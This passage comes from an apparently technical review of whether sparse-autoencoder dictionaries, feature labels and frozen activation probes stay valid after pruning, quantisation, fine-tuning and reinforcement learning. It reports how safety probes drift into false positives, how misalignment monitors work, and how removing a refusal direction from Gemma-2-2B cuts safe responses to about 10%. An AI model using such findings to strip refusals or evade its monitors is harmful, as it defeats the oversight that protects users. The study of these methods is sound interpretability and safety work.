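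Transfer also seems to work in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on base models and report that the dictionaries stay faithful after instruction tuning. To calculate explained variance, they divide the error by the activations' mean squared length instead of their variance. This gives a higher score than the usual formula if the average activation is far from zero, so their percentages aren't comparable with the ones above.

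### Pruning and quantisation

Compression is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and at moderate levels it also has little effect on a dictionary's reconstruction. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google's public dictionaries to pruned Gemma models. They compared magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which also considers the size of each weight's inputs.

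| Model | Weights removed | FVU, Wanda | FVU, magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 | 0% | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Gemma 2 | 30% | 0.283 | 0.369 |

They conclude that developers who prune moderately with Wanda can keep their dictionaries. The figures support this as far as reconstruction goes. But an FVU of 0.011 is very low for a dictionary with only 11 active features, and it may mean that a few very large coordinates make up most of the variance. The dictionary could then reconstruct much of the rest badly without a visible rise in FVU. After magnitude pruning removed half the weights, the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5, a much larger relative change than one would expect from most of the FVUs.

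Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how rounding a model's weights affects individual features. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits, ran the same tokens through the original and rounded models, and encoded both sets of activations with one frozen dictionary. For each feature active on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan then computed the correlation between its activations before and after rounding. A feature "survived" if this correlation was above 0.9 and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

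The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B and the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its cross-entropy loss (lower is better). Duan measured perplexity on separate blocks of 256 tokens and, in a second test, on overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens.

| Bits | Perplexity, blocks | Perplexity, windows | Mean correlation | Survived | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | +0.8% | 0.966 | 99.1% | 0% |
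| 7 | −5.6% | −6.5% | 0.943 | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | −3.4% | 0.891 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | Not tested | 0.764 | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | Not tested | 0.494 | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while almost a fifth of the features fell below the survival cut-off. A developer who checked only perplexity would have seen no reason to test the dictionary. The improvement needs some caution because the test conditions may not have suited the model. Before rounding, its perplexity was 459 on the blocks and 46 on the windows, which is high for a model of this size on Wikipedia text. Duan repeated the block test on five samples and found the same improvement each time, but that doesn't rule out a problem with the conditions.

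The survival rates also depend on the cut-off. At 6 bits, the average correlation in Gemma was 0.891, so many features probably missed 0.9 narrowly. In Pythia at 6 bits, 62% of features survived with a cut-off of 0.9, compared with 80% at 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. Most features at this precision had become noisier versions of the originals. At 4 bits, more than half of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5, too low to count as intact under any reasonable cut-off.

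Rounding damaged weak features most. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activations, 5% survived rounding to 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Duan's explanation is that rounding disturbs the activations, and only strong features stand out above the disturbance. Magnitude pruning damaged nearly the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the damage from the two methods. Pruning 16% of the weights left only 39% of Gemma's features above the cut-off.

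This pattern may also explain why reconstruction can look good in a compressed model. Strong features contribute most to the reconstruction, so errors in the weak ones add little to the FVU. However, Duan didn't measure reconstruction error, and Borobia and colleagues used different pruning levels, so no single experiment has yet confirmed this.

By comparison, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that frozen probes lost almost no AUC under quantisation, even with a 4-bit format. The two findings are compatible because a dictionary's cut-offs make its features more sensitive to small changes than a probe's score. The methods also differed, as the dictionary study examined one layer of Gemma and used plain rounding with one scale per output channel, which is cruder than most methods developers use in practice.

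### Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet

Full fine-tuning can change a model so much that the old dictionary becomes useless. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) show this for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features, 16 active at a time, on the output of CLIP's image encoder. They then fine-tuned the encoder to classify ImageNet photographs and applied the same dictionary. Feature overlap in the table is the share of active features that the original and fine-tuned models have in common, averaged over images.

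| Fine-tuning method | FVU | Feature overlap | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Standard, then averaging with the original weights | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Penalty on any change in the output vector | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Penalty on newly active features | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

After standard fine-tuning, the dictionary's reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. The version of FVU used here counts a constant offset as error, so a uniform shift in the activations could explain part of the rise in FVU. It can't explain all of it, because CKA, which ignores such shifts, also fell to 0.40.

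The result is a warning about heavy fine-tuning, but it doesn't predict how large the loss would be in language models. The dictionary reconstructed the encoder's final output, which the new training objective acts on directly, whereas the language-model dictionaries above reconstructed activations from middle layers. The fine-tuning was also long, at ten passes through ImageNet. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones roughly halved the FVU, so the amount of weight change matters.

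### Good reconstruction with different features

With the penalty on changes in CLIP's output vector, the reconstruction error did not reveal that the active features had changed. The FVU stayed at 0.23, almost exactly the original value, but the feature overlap fell to 0.67. If the overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either model, about 13 of the 16 active features stayed the same for a typical image and three were replaced.

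Gupte and colleagues explain how such a gap can arise. In their simplified dictionary, the reconstruction depends only on the space that the directions span, and many sets of directions span the same space. If W holds one set and Q is any rotation within that space, then W′ = WQ gives exactly the same reconstruction:

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well with completely different features. For example, if two features lie along the axes of a plane, an input at (1, 0) activates only the first. A dictionary with both directions turned by 45° reconstructs the input just as well, but it needs both features, each with a strength of about 0.71. If a concept lies along the first axis, a linear probe on all the features would detect it equally well with either dictionary, but a person looking for a single feature that represents it would find one only in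 the first. Real dictionaries have less freedom because they must keep most features at zero, so this example shows only that features can change without making reconstruction worse.

Scores based on loss are even weaker evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained dictionaries with versions whose encoder or decoder stays at random values. The partly random dictionaries matched the trained ones on cross-entropy loss, although in one comparison the best of them explained about 13% less variance. A transferred dictionary can therefore preserve the model's loss without having meaningful features.

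Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary, as Karvonen and colleagues' tests also showed. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries on base and fine-tuned models and used their features to recognise machine-written text. The dictionaries for the fine-tuned models had lower error and fewer active features on average, but those for the base models were far better at the task. Because the dictionaries were trained on different models, some of the difference in performance may come from what the models represent.

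## Whether feature labels keep their meaning

A dictionary can reconstruct an updated model's activations well and still mislead someone who reads its labels, which describe the text that activated each feature on the old checkpoint. A label can fail after an update in three ways:

- **Different inputs.** The feature now activates on other text, so the description is wrong.
- **Different effect.** The feature activates on the same text but does something else to the model's output. The description is still right, but it misleads anyone who uses it to predict behaviour.
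- **Missing concept.** The updated model represents something that has no feature in the dictionary, so no label mentions it.

A concept missing from the autoencoder's dictionary can also make existing labels wrong. If the concept's direction lies between those of an apology feature and a legal-disclaimer feature, both features may activate on text that contains neither apologies nor disclaimers.

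### Different features on the same tokens

Galichin and colleagues use the term feature drift for changes in when and how strongly existing features activate. To measure it, they took the tokens of pretraining text where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, encoded both activations with the base model's dictionary and compared the sets of active features, A_base and A_chat:

overlap = |A_base ∩ A_chat| / |A_base ∪ A_chat|.

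Across six pairs of models and three depths, the overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 features active at a time in each model, an overlap of 0.1 means the two models share about 18 of them, and 0.5 means they share about 67.

The result applies only to the 13 to 17% of tokens where the models differ most, and Galichin and colleagues don't report the overlap on other tokens for comparison. Some of the turnover may also come from features close to the cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied dictionaries of the same type on small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero at one layer changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in feature activations. Li counts a case even if only one feature switches, so this effect alone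 probably can't explain the loss of 82 features out of 100, but it could make the overlap overstate the change in meaning.

A low overlap also doesn't show which labels are wrong. A feature labelled "legal text" might stop activating on a few legal tokens but still activate only on legal text. To test its label, a researcher would have to check what the feature activates on across many inputs.

### Refusal in Gemma-2-2B

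Galichin and colleagues came closer to such a test in a study of how Gemma-2-2B refuses harmful requests.

1. They computed a refusal direction in the chat model, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. They used layer 15 and the last token before the reply.
2. They encoded activations with the base model's dictionary and ranked the features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They made one ranking for the base model and another for the chat model.
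3. They combined the top features of each ranking, with non-negative weights, into the closest possible approximation of the refusal direction.
4. They removed each approximation from the chat model's activations on 100 harmful prompts, and added it on 100 harmless ones.

Only five features appeared in the top 64 of both rankings. The table shows the cosine between each approximation and the refusal direction.

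| Features combined | Selected on the base model | Selected on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The approximation built from 64 chat-selected features controlled refusal well. Removing it cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts. Removing the approximation built from base-selected features cut the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it caused refusals on fewer than 5% of harmless prompts.

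Features that the dictionary learned from the base model separate harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, but most of them aren't the ones that did so in the base model. A label based on their activations in the base model would probably not mention harmful requests. However, the base model has no chat format, so Galichin and colleagues gave it a plainer prompt and read its activations at the line break after the instruction. This may account for part of the difference between the rankings. A feature that ranked 65th in one model would also count as unshared. Because they changed activations only in the chat model, the experiment doesn't show whether the features' effects had changed.

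*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also used base-model dictionaries to find features that affect refusal in chat models. It reports that some of the selected features were hard to interpret or had no obvious connection to refusal.

### How a refusal feature's label can mislead

Galichin and colleagues don't report labels for individual features, but Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, describes some of the features behind a different kind of refusal. When Qwen3-1.7B can't answer a factual question, it sometimes declines and sometimes makes up an answer. In a public dictionary, the direction that leads to declining splits into features for refusal openings, apologies, official language and hedging. Kazei added the refusal-opening feature alone on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, and a refusal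 opening became the most likely next token on all 30. Most of the openings from such interventions began with "As".

Someone who labelled this feature from web pages alone might have called it "'as' introducing a role, as in 'as a doctor'". This hypothetical label could be accurate on one model and misleading on another. Someone searching the labels for "refusal" would miss the feature, and someone who saw it activate would think of job titles.

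A researcher who scores the label could also miss the problem. Suppose a language model, the scorer, uses the label to sort 100 snippets that activate the feature and 100 that don't. On the old checkpoint, it gets 90 of each right, for a score of 0.90. With the chat model, 60 of the 100 activating snippets are questions that the chat model can't answer. If the scorer identifies 36 of the other 40 but none of these questions, and still gets 90 of the non-activating snippets right, the score falls to (0.36 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.63. A researcher who repeated the test only on web pages would still get 0.90.

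Relabeling the feature "refusal" wouldn't be quite right either. In Qwen3-1.7B, only about a third of the refusal openings that Kazei produced by changing activations turned into refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to write the opening words without changing its activations led to refusals at the same rate. The feature seems to control how the reply begins, and the opening words then make a refusal more likely.

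### The same direction with a new effect

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, provide the clearest evidence that a direction's effect can change. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model drops a line of thought and returns to an earlier step. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it caused backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled version of the same base model, but not in the base model itself. A label based on the direction's effect in the base model would therefore not have mentioned backtracking.

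They worked with a direction in the residual stream rather than a labelled dictionary feature, and they suspect that several directions together produce backtracking. The experiment also doesn't establish that the direction is active on the same inputs in both models.

Labels based on activating text are particularly poor at describing features that suppress something, because that text needn't contain what the feature suppresses. In *SAE on activation differences*, Jacob and Santiago trained a dictionary on the differences between the activations of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. One of its features seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. To test this, they built a hybrid that used the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights after it. In 42% of 1,000 samples, the hybrid followed an offer to help "with any questions" with the words "or concerns". Adding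 the feature reduced this to 2%. Jacob and Santiago did this work in two weeks and call their findings preliminary.

### Fine-tuning studies that reuse old labels

Two studies from 2026 use an old dictionary to describe what fine-tuning changed, and both assume that its features kept their meaning. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics examples, and compared feature activations at layer 25 before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Zeroing the most-changed features quickly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, while zeroing random features did little harm.

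Random features are a weak comparison, because most features are inactive on any given token and removing them does nothing. Three quarters of the change lies outside the top 100 features. The result shows that the change is concentrated, but not that the other features stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues justify using one dictionary for both models by citing *Gemma Scope* for the claim that a feature usually represents similar concepts after fine-tuning. They don't test this claim on their own models, but one of their results is compatible with it. They put worked solutions in the original model's prompt, without changing any weights, and found the 100 features that changed most. Of these, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under fine-tuning. A feature can therefore change a lot on mathematics questions without changing meaning. Fine-tuning may have made the model treat more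 inputs as mathematics problems.

Chopra described which features the four fine-tunes affected using existing labels for Gemma 3 1B IT from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Chopra first found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, then moved the original activations along each direction by a typical amount to see which features switched on or off most often. GPT-5.4-mini sorted these features' labels into seven groups, such as code, reasoning and safety.

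Four of the ten features examined at layer 22 after training on logical inference had labels about code. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. But the labels may be incomplete. A feature labelled "code" might respond to any rigid format, including that of the logic questions. Chopra didn't test the labels on the fine-tuned models, so the data fit either explanation.

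Chopra's method always selects the ten features that switched most often for each direction, so the number of features in the results isn't evidence that fine-tuning affects only a small set. The results also depend on the size of the dictionary. For the tool-calling fine-tune, the share of selected features with labels unrelated to any assistant skill fell from 42.5% with a dictionary of 16,000 features to 12% with one of 262,000.

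### Crosscoders and chat-only features

An old dictionary can't show directly that a concept is missing from it. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by training one dictionary on two models at once. Both models read the same text. The encoder turns each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths fⱼ(x), and each feature has a separate direction in each model:

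h̃_base(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_base + b_base

h̃_chat(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_chat + b_chat

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths of the two directions with

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ_chat‖ − ‖dⱼ_base‖) / max(‖dⱼ_chat‖, ‖dⱼ_base‖)].

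They call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They call it shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The original training method can make features look chat-only when they are not. It adds a penalty of fⱼ(x) · (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖) for each feature, and Minder and colleagues identify two problems with this penalty.

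**Complete shrinkage** occurs when the penalty removes a weak base direction entirely. Suppose a concept's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, its feature always has strength 1, and the penalty has weight 0.4. For a true length c, the learned length b minimises (c − b)² + 0.4b, which gives b = c − 0.2, or zero if c is below 0.2. The learned length is therefore 0.8 for the chat direction and 0 for the base direction, so Δ is 1 even though both models represent the concept.

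In **latent decoupling**, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one chat-only and one base-only, instead of one shared feature. The total penalty is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine of 1 between their directions.

One proposal is BatchTopK training, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. This discourages duplicate features for one concept, because they would take up two of a limited number of places.

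They also developed a check called Latent Scaling. For each feature, it finds the factor β that scales the chat direction to best fit the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it's equally present in both. They detect shrinkage by applying this calculation to the crosscoder's reconstruction errors, and decoupling by applying it to the reconstructions.

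On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this check. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but more of them were genuine.

A second test measured how much the features matter to the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's. From the BatchTopK crosscoder they took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ. The top half of these closed 50% of the gap on nine tokens near the start of each reply, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the original method, the bottom half closed more of the gap on these tokens than the top half, so Δ did not indicate how important a feature was.

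Many of the chat-only features that survive the correction are easy to interpret. One is active on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the opposite. Others respond to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Using the chat model's activations at these markers, and the base model's everywhere else, brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as using the most chat-specific half of the features did. Web pages rarely contain such markers, so a label written from pretraining text can't describe what a feature does at them.

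More recent work adapts crosscoders to other kinds of update. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is a version for narrow fine-tunes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different architectures and reserves some features for each model from the start, so it could help when an old dictionary doesn't fit a new release at all. The crosscoder's features would still need new labels.

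### Does tuning reuse features or add new ones?

If fine-tuning mostly reuses old features, a developer can keep the dictionary and rewrite the labels that have become wrong, but if it adds many new ones, the dictionary needs new directions. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses old features. They cite their own results, those of Ward and colleagues, and two studies of how models acquire bad traits in fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found "misaligned persona" features that already existed in the base model and became stronger. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced changes in personality to directions that were present before fine-tuning.

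The evidence for new features comes mainly from dictionaries trained to find differences between models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports features for tool use and apologies that are specific to the tuned model, and Minder and colleagues' chat-only features pass a stricter test. Jacob and Santiago are more cautious, calling the distinction between exclusive and shared features blurry because features exclusive to one model often resemble features exclusive to the other.

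Much of this disagreement may be about terminology. Suppose that a direction d is active only on apologies in the base model, and that tuning makes it active on harmful requests too. Because the base model's activations on harmful requests don't contain d, a crosscoder could learn a feature for these requests with d as its chat direction and zero as its base direction. The feature would be chat-only and would pass Latent Scaling, even though d already existed in the base model. Galichin and colleagues would call this change drift. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new activation pattern. A dictionary trained on activation differences has the same limitation. A simple first test would be to compare chat-only directions with those in the base model's dictionary.

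The case for reuse also has a weakness. A dictionary has many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of old directions can imitate a new one. In the refusal experiment, the approximation built from the 64 chat-selected features captures only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, as measured by the squared cosine between the two. The rest may lie along other old features, since the method used only 64 and didn't allow negative weights, or along directions that the dictionary lacks. The results show that tuning reuses some old features, including important ones, but they don't rule out that it also adds many new ones.

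### A retrained dictionary has different features

Training a new dictionary on the updated model doesn't preserve the labels, because even two dictionaries for the same model learn partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values.

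To compare the two dictionaries, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

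Paulo and Belrose also compared the labels of some feature pairs. They picked examples where the label was good in the first dictionary and, if the features didn't match, poor in the second. Their table therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

| Cosine | Label in the first dictionary | Label of its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | Characters inside a longer word, often not in English |
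| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations | Punctuation marks |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols after numbers | Percent symbols after numbers |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency | Adverbs of frequency |

The feature for Supreme Court citations was missing from the second dictionary, but its label was accurate, so it wasn't just noise. Even among nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

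Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap increased with longer training and decreased as dictionaries had more features. It was also higher for dictionaries that use a sparsity penalty than for those that keep only the K largest entries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Their criterion for a match was easier to meet than Paulo and Belrose's, because it required a cosine of 0.7 only between decoder directions. The model and dictionary size also differed between the two studies.

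Most features reappeared in nearly all the dictionaries or in almost none. The unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones), and their labels more often described fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each dictionary, so different training runs seem to divide this region in different ways.

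A developer who retrains a dictionary can therefore expect many of the important features to return, though in a different order, but many labels for rarer features will not match any feature in the new dictionary. Some of these mismatches would occur even without the update, and comparing two dictionaries trained on the old checkpoint gives a baseline for them. Suppose 42% of features match between those two dictionaries, and 38% match between dictionaries for the old and new checkpoints. The update may then account for only four percentage points of the mismatch, rather than all 62.

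### Testing old labels on an updated model

No published study appears to have scored a dictionary's old labels on an updated model, although Paulo and colleagues' scoring method would work there. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used this method to score the labels of 540 features for about $45.

To apply the method after an update, a researcher would collect new activating and non-activating snippets from the updated model, including text in its chat format, and compare three scores:

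- the old label on the old model, to show how accurate it was to begin with
- the old label on the updated model
- a new label, written from the updated model's activations, on the updated model

If the old label's score falls on the updated model and the new label scores well, the feature now has a different meaning, but one that is still easy to describe. If both labels score badly, the feature may no longer respond to anything coherent. This test covers only the inputs that activate a feature. To find out whether the feature's effect has changed, the researcher would have to add it to both models, or remove it from both, and compare their outputs.

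## Drift over many updates: reinforcement learning, long training runs and online learning

Most of the studies above compare two checkpoints, but a deployed model may go through dozens of updates. Small changes add up faster when they point the same way. Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each update shifts them by 0.05. If the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate, one upward shift raises that rate to about 1.1%. After 100 upward shifts, the scores have risen by 5 and the probe flags more than 99% of benign prompts. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower the scores, the shifts partly cancel, and their typical total after 100 updates is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. The false-positive rate is then 3.4% after a net rise of that size and 0.2% after a net fall.

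Rotations behave similarly. Thirty rotations of 3° in the same plane turn the separating direction by 90°, which leaves the old probe no better than chance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a hundred rotations of 3° in unrelated directions turn it by only about 29°, because the cosines multiply (cos 3° ≈ 0.9986, and 0.9986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

A developer who compares each model only with the previous one can miss slow drift. If every update multiplies the false-positive rate by 1.3, each update stays below Shire and Kim's cut-off of 2, but after three updates the rate has more than doubled.

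### Frozen and refitted probes during a coding run

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a probe through a reinforcement-learning run and found that its losses in accuracy accumulated. They used public checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B from a run that started from the base model and rewarded it for coding. Each test prompt lists several names with a one-word task for each, adds distracting text and then asks for one name's task. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token, scores each of 25 candidate tasks with a separate weight vector and picks the one with the highest score, so the results are accuracies, not AUCs.

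| Probe | Accuracy on the base model | Accuracy at the end of the run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

The rank correlation between training step and the frozen probe's accuracy was −1, so accuracy fell from each checkpoint to the next. We can't tell from this correlation whether the decline was slowing.

The loss is much larger than in the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined, where the activations hardly changed. The two studies used different models, rewards and probes. A probe that chooses among 25 candidates also has more decision boundaries that can become inaccurate than one that separates two classes. Reinforcement learning can therefore harm a frozen probe, even though it often changes few weights.

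The result comes from a single training run. Ravulapalli and Chadha used 300 prompts in other tests of this run. With that many, each accuracy would have a standard error of about two to three percentage points, so the final gap between the two probes would be uncertain by a few points. The public release also lacks the batches of raw results behind the reinforcement-learning figures.

### Why the gap doesn't measure rotation

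Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against splitting the frozen probe's loss into 0.072 for information that the model lost (because the refitted probe lost that much too) and 0.078 for rotation. This split can fail for several reasons.

A frozen probe with many classes can lose accuracy without any rotation. If an update adds the same vector δ to every activation, the score for class k changes by w_k·δ, where w_k is the probe's weight vector for that class. This change differs between classes. For example, if the correct class's score falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and a wrong class's score rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the probe now picks the wrong class, although the activations for different classes are as far apart as before. New offsets would fix this without changing the weight vectors.

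The refitted probe's drop in accuracy doesn't cleanly measure lost information either, since the model may still hold the information where a linear probe on one layer can't read it. A refitted probe can also use signals that weren't there before. If the run destroyed signals that contributed 0.150 to accuracy and created new ones that contributed 0.078, the two probes would end at the same accuracies as in the table without any rotation.

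In the same run, with ten names in the prompt, the model's own answers fell from 59% to 51% correct over 2,400 steps, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend. This adds to the doubt about whether the run made the tasks harder to read from the activations. There is stronger evidence that the frozen probe became stale.

Two more tests would help separate the causes. Resetting only the frozen probe's offsets would show how much of its drop in performance comes from a common shift. Applying the final refitted probe to the base model would show whether the probe relies on signals the base model lacks.

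### A fixed dictionary during reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a dictionary through a reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50, giving 13 checkpoints including the starting model. The dictionary has 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time, and is applied to activations at the last token of the prompt in layer 27 of 28.

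The overlap between the active features at each checkpoint and those at the start fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. If the overlap is an average over prompts, 0.716 means that about 27 of the 32 active features stayed the same for a typical prompt and five were replaced. Unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, so a developer who tracked only reconstruction error would have missed almost all of this turnover.

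These figures describe a favourable case, because Du and colleagues trained the dictionary on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints, including the final one. A dictionary trained only on the starting model might reconstruct the later checkpoints less well. The pooled dictionary also left more than half the variance unexplained from the beginning, so the overlap would not reflect changes in that part.

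Drift was largest in the late layers. Du and colleagues measured how much each feature's average activation changed. The largest change was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Each layer had its own dictionary, so differences between dictionaries may account for some of the rise. Still, Chopra's fine-tunes also changed late layers more than early ones. One likely reason is that the residual stream at a late layer contains the changes from all the layers before it.

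Among the features that grew stronger, about 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps. This doesn't show that drift stops by itself, because the learning rate shrank towards zero during the run. Du and colleagues found that the shrinking rate caused the plateau in the model's performance. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 41%. They don't report feature overlap for the longer run, so we don't know how far the dictionary would have drifted.

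The features that grew stronger mostly respond to formatting, such as paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and formula delimiters. Adding their directions to the starting model raised the share of answers in the required format from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% after reinforcement learning. These directions already had their effect before training, unlike the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found.

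How features drift in one run only partly predicts how they will drift in the next. Across four reinforcement-learning algorithms, the rank correlation between the feature changes averaged 0.42. For two of the algorithms, the sets of features that weakened most overlapped by 0.61, but the sets that strengthened most overlapped by only 0.28.

A dictionary trained before fine-tuning can help detect harmful changes during it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trained small dictionaries of 256 features only on base models and applied them unchanged at every fine-tuning checkpoint. Regression models used the changes in feature activations to predict emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. The features don't need to keep their meaning, because the regression models are fitted to 100 to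 160 earlier checkpoints to find which changes accompany the bad behaviour.

### Following features through pretraining

Public pretraining checkpoints cover much longer spans than any fine-tuning run, but researchers need a way to decide whether features at two checkpoints are the same. They can use a fixed dictionary, which keeps the same directions at every checkpoint. SAE-Track, introduced in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), continues training the previous checkpoint's dictionary on the next checkpoint's activations. A crosscoder learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once. Researchers can also train a separate dictionary at every checkpoint and match the features afterwards.

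| Method | What links a feature across checkpoints | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary | The same encoder and directions throughout | A feature that moved can look as if it vanished |
| SAE-Track | Each dictionary starts from the previous one | May miss new features |
| Crosscoder | One activation shared by all checkpoints | More unused features when checkpoints are far apart |
| Separate dictionaries | Similar activations on the same text | Random differences between dictionaries look like births and deaths |

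Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that when a feature in a fixed dictionary stops activating on the same images, the model may have lost the feature, rotated it or split it into several. They therefore also train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and use whichever method gives the higher similarity. In the image models they studied, features also moved between layers, mostly early in training and more often towards earlier layers. A probe tied to one layer could therefore stop detecting a feature that the model still has.

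*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) used separate dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven points between the random starting weights and the end of training at step 143,000. Two features counted as a match if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature was "born" when it first appeared without a match, and "died" when it had no successor.

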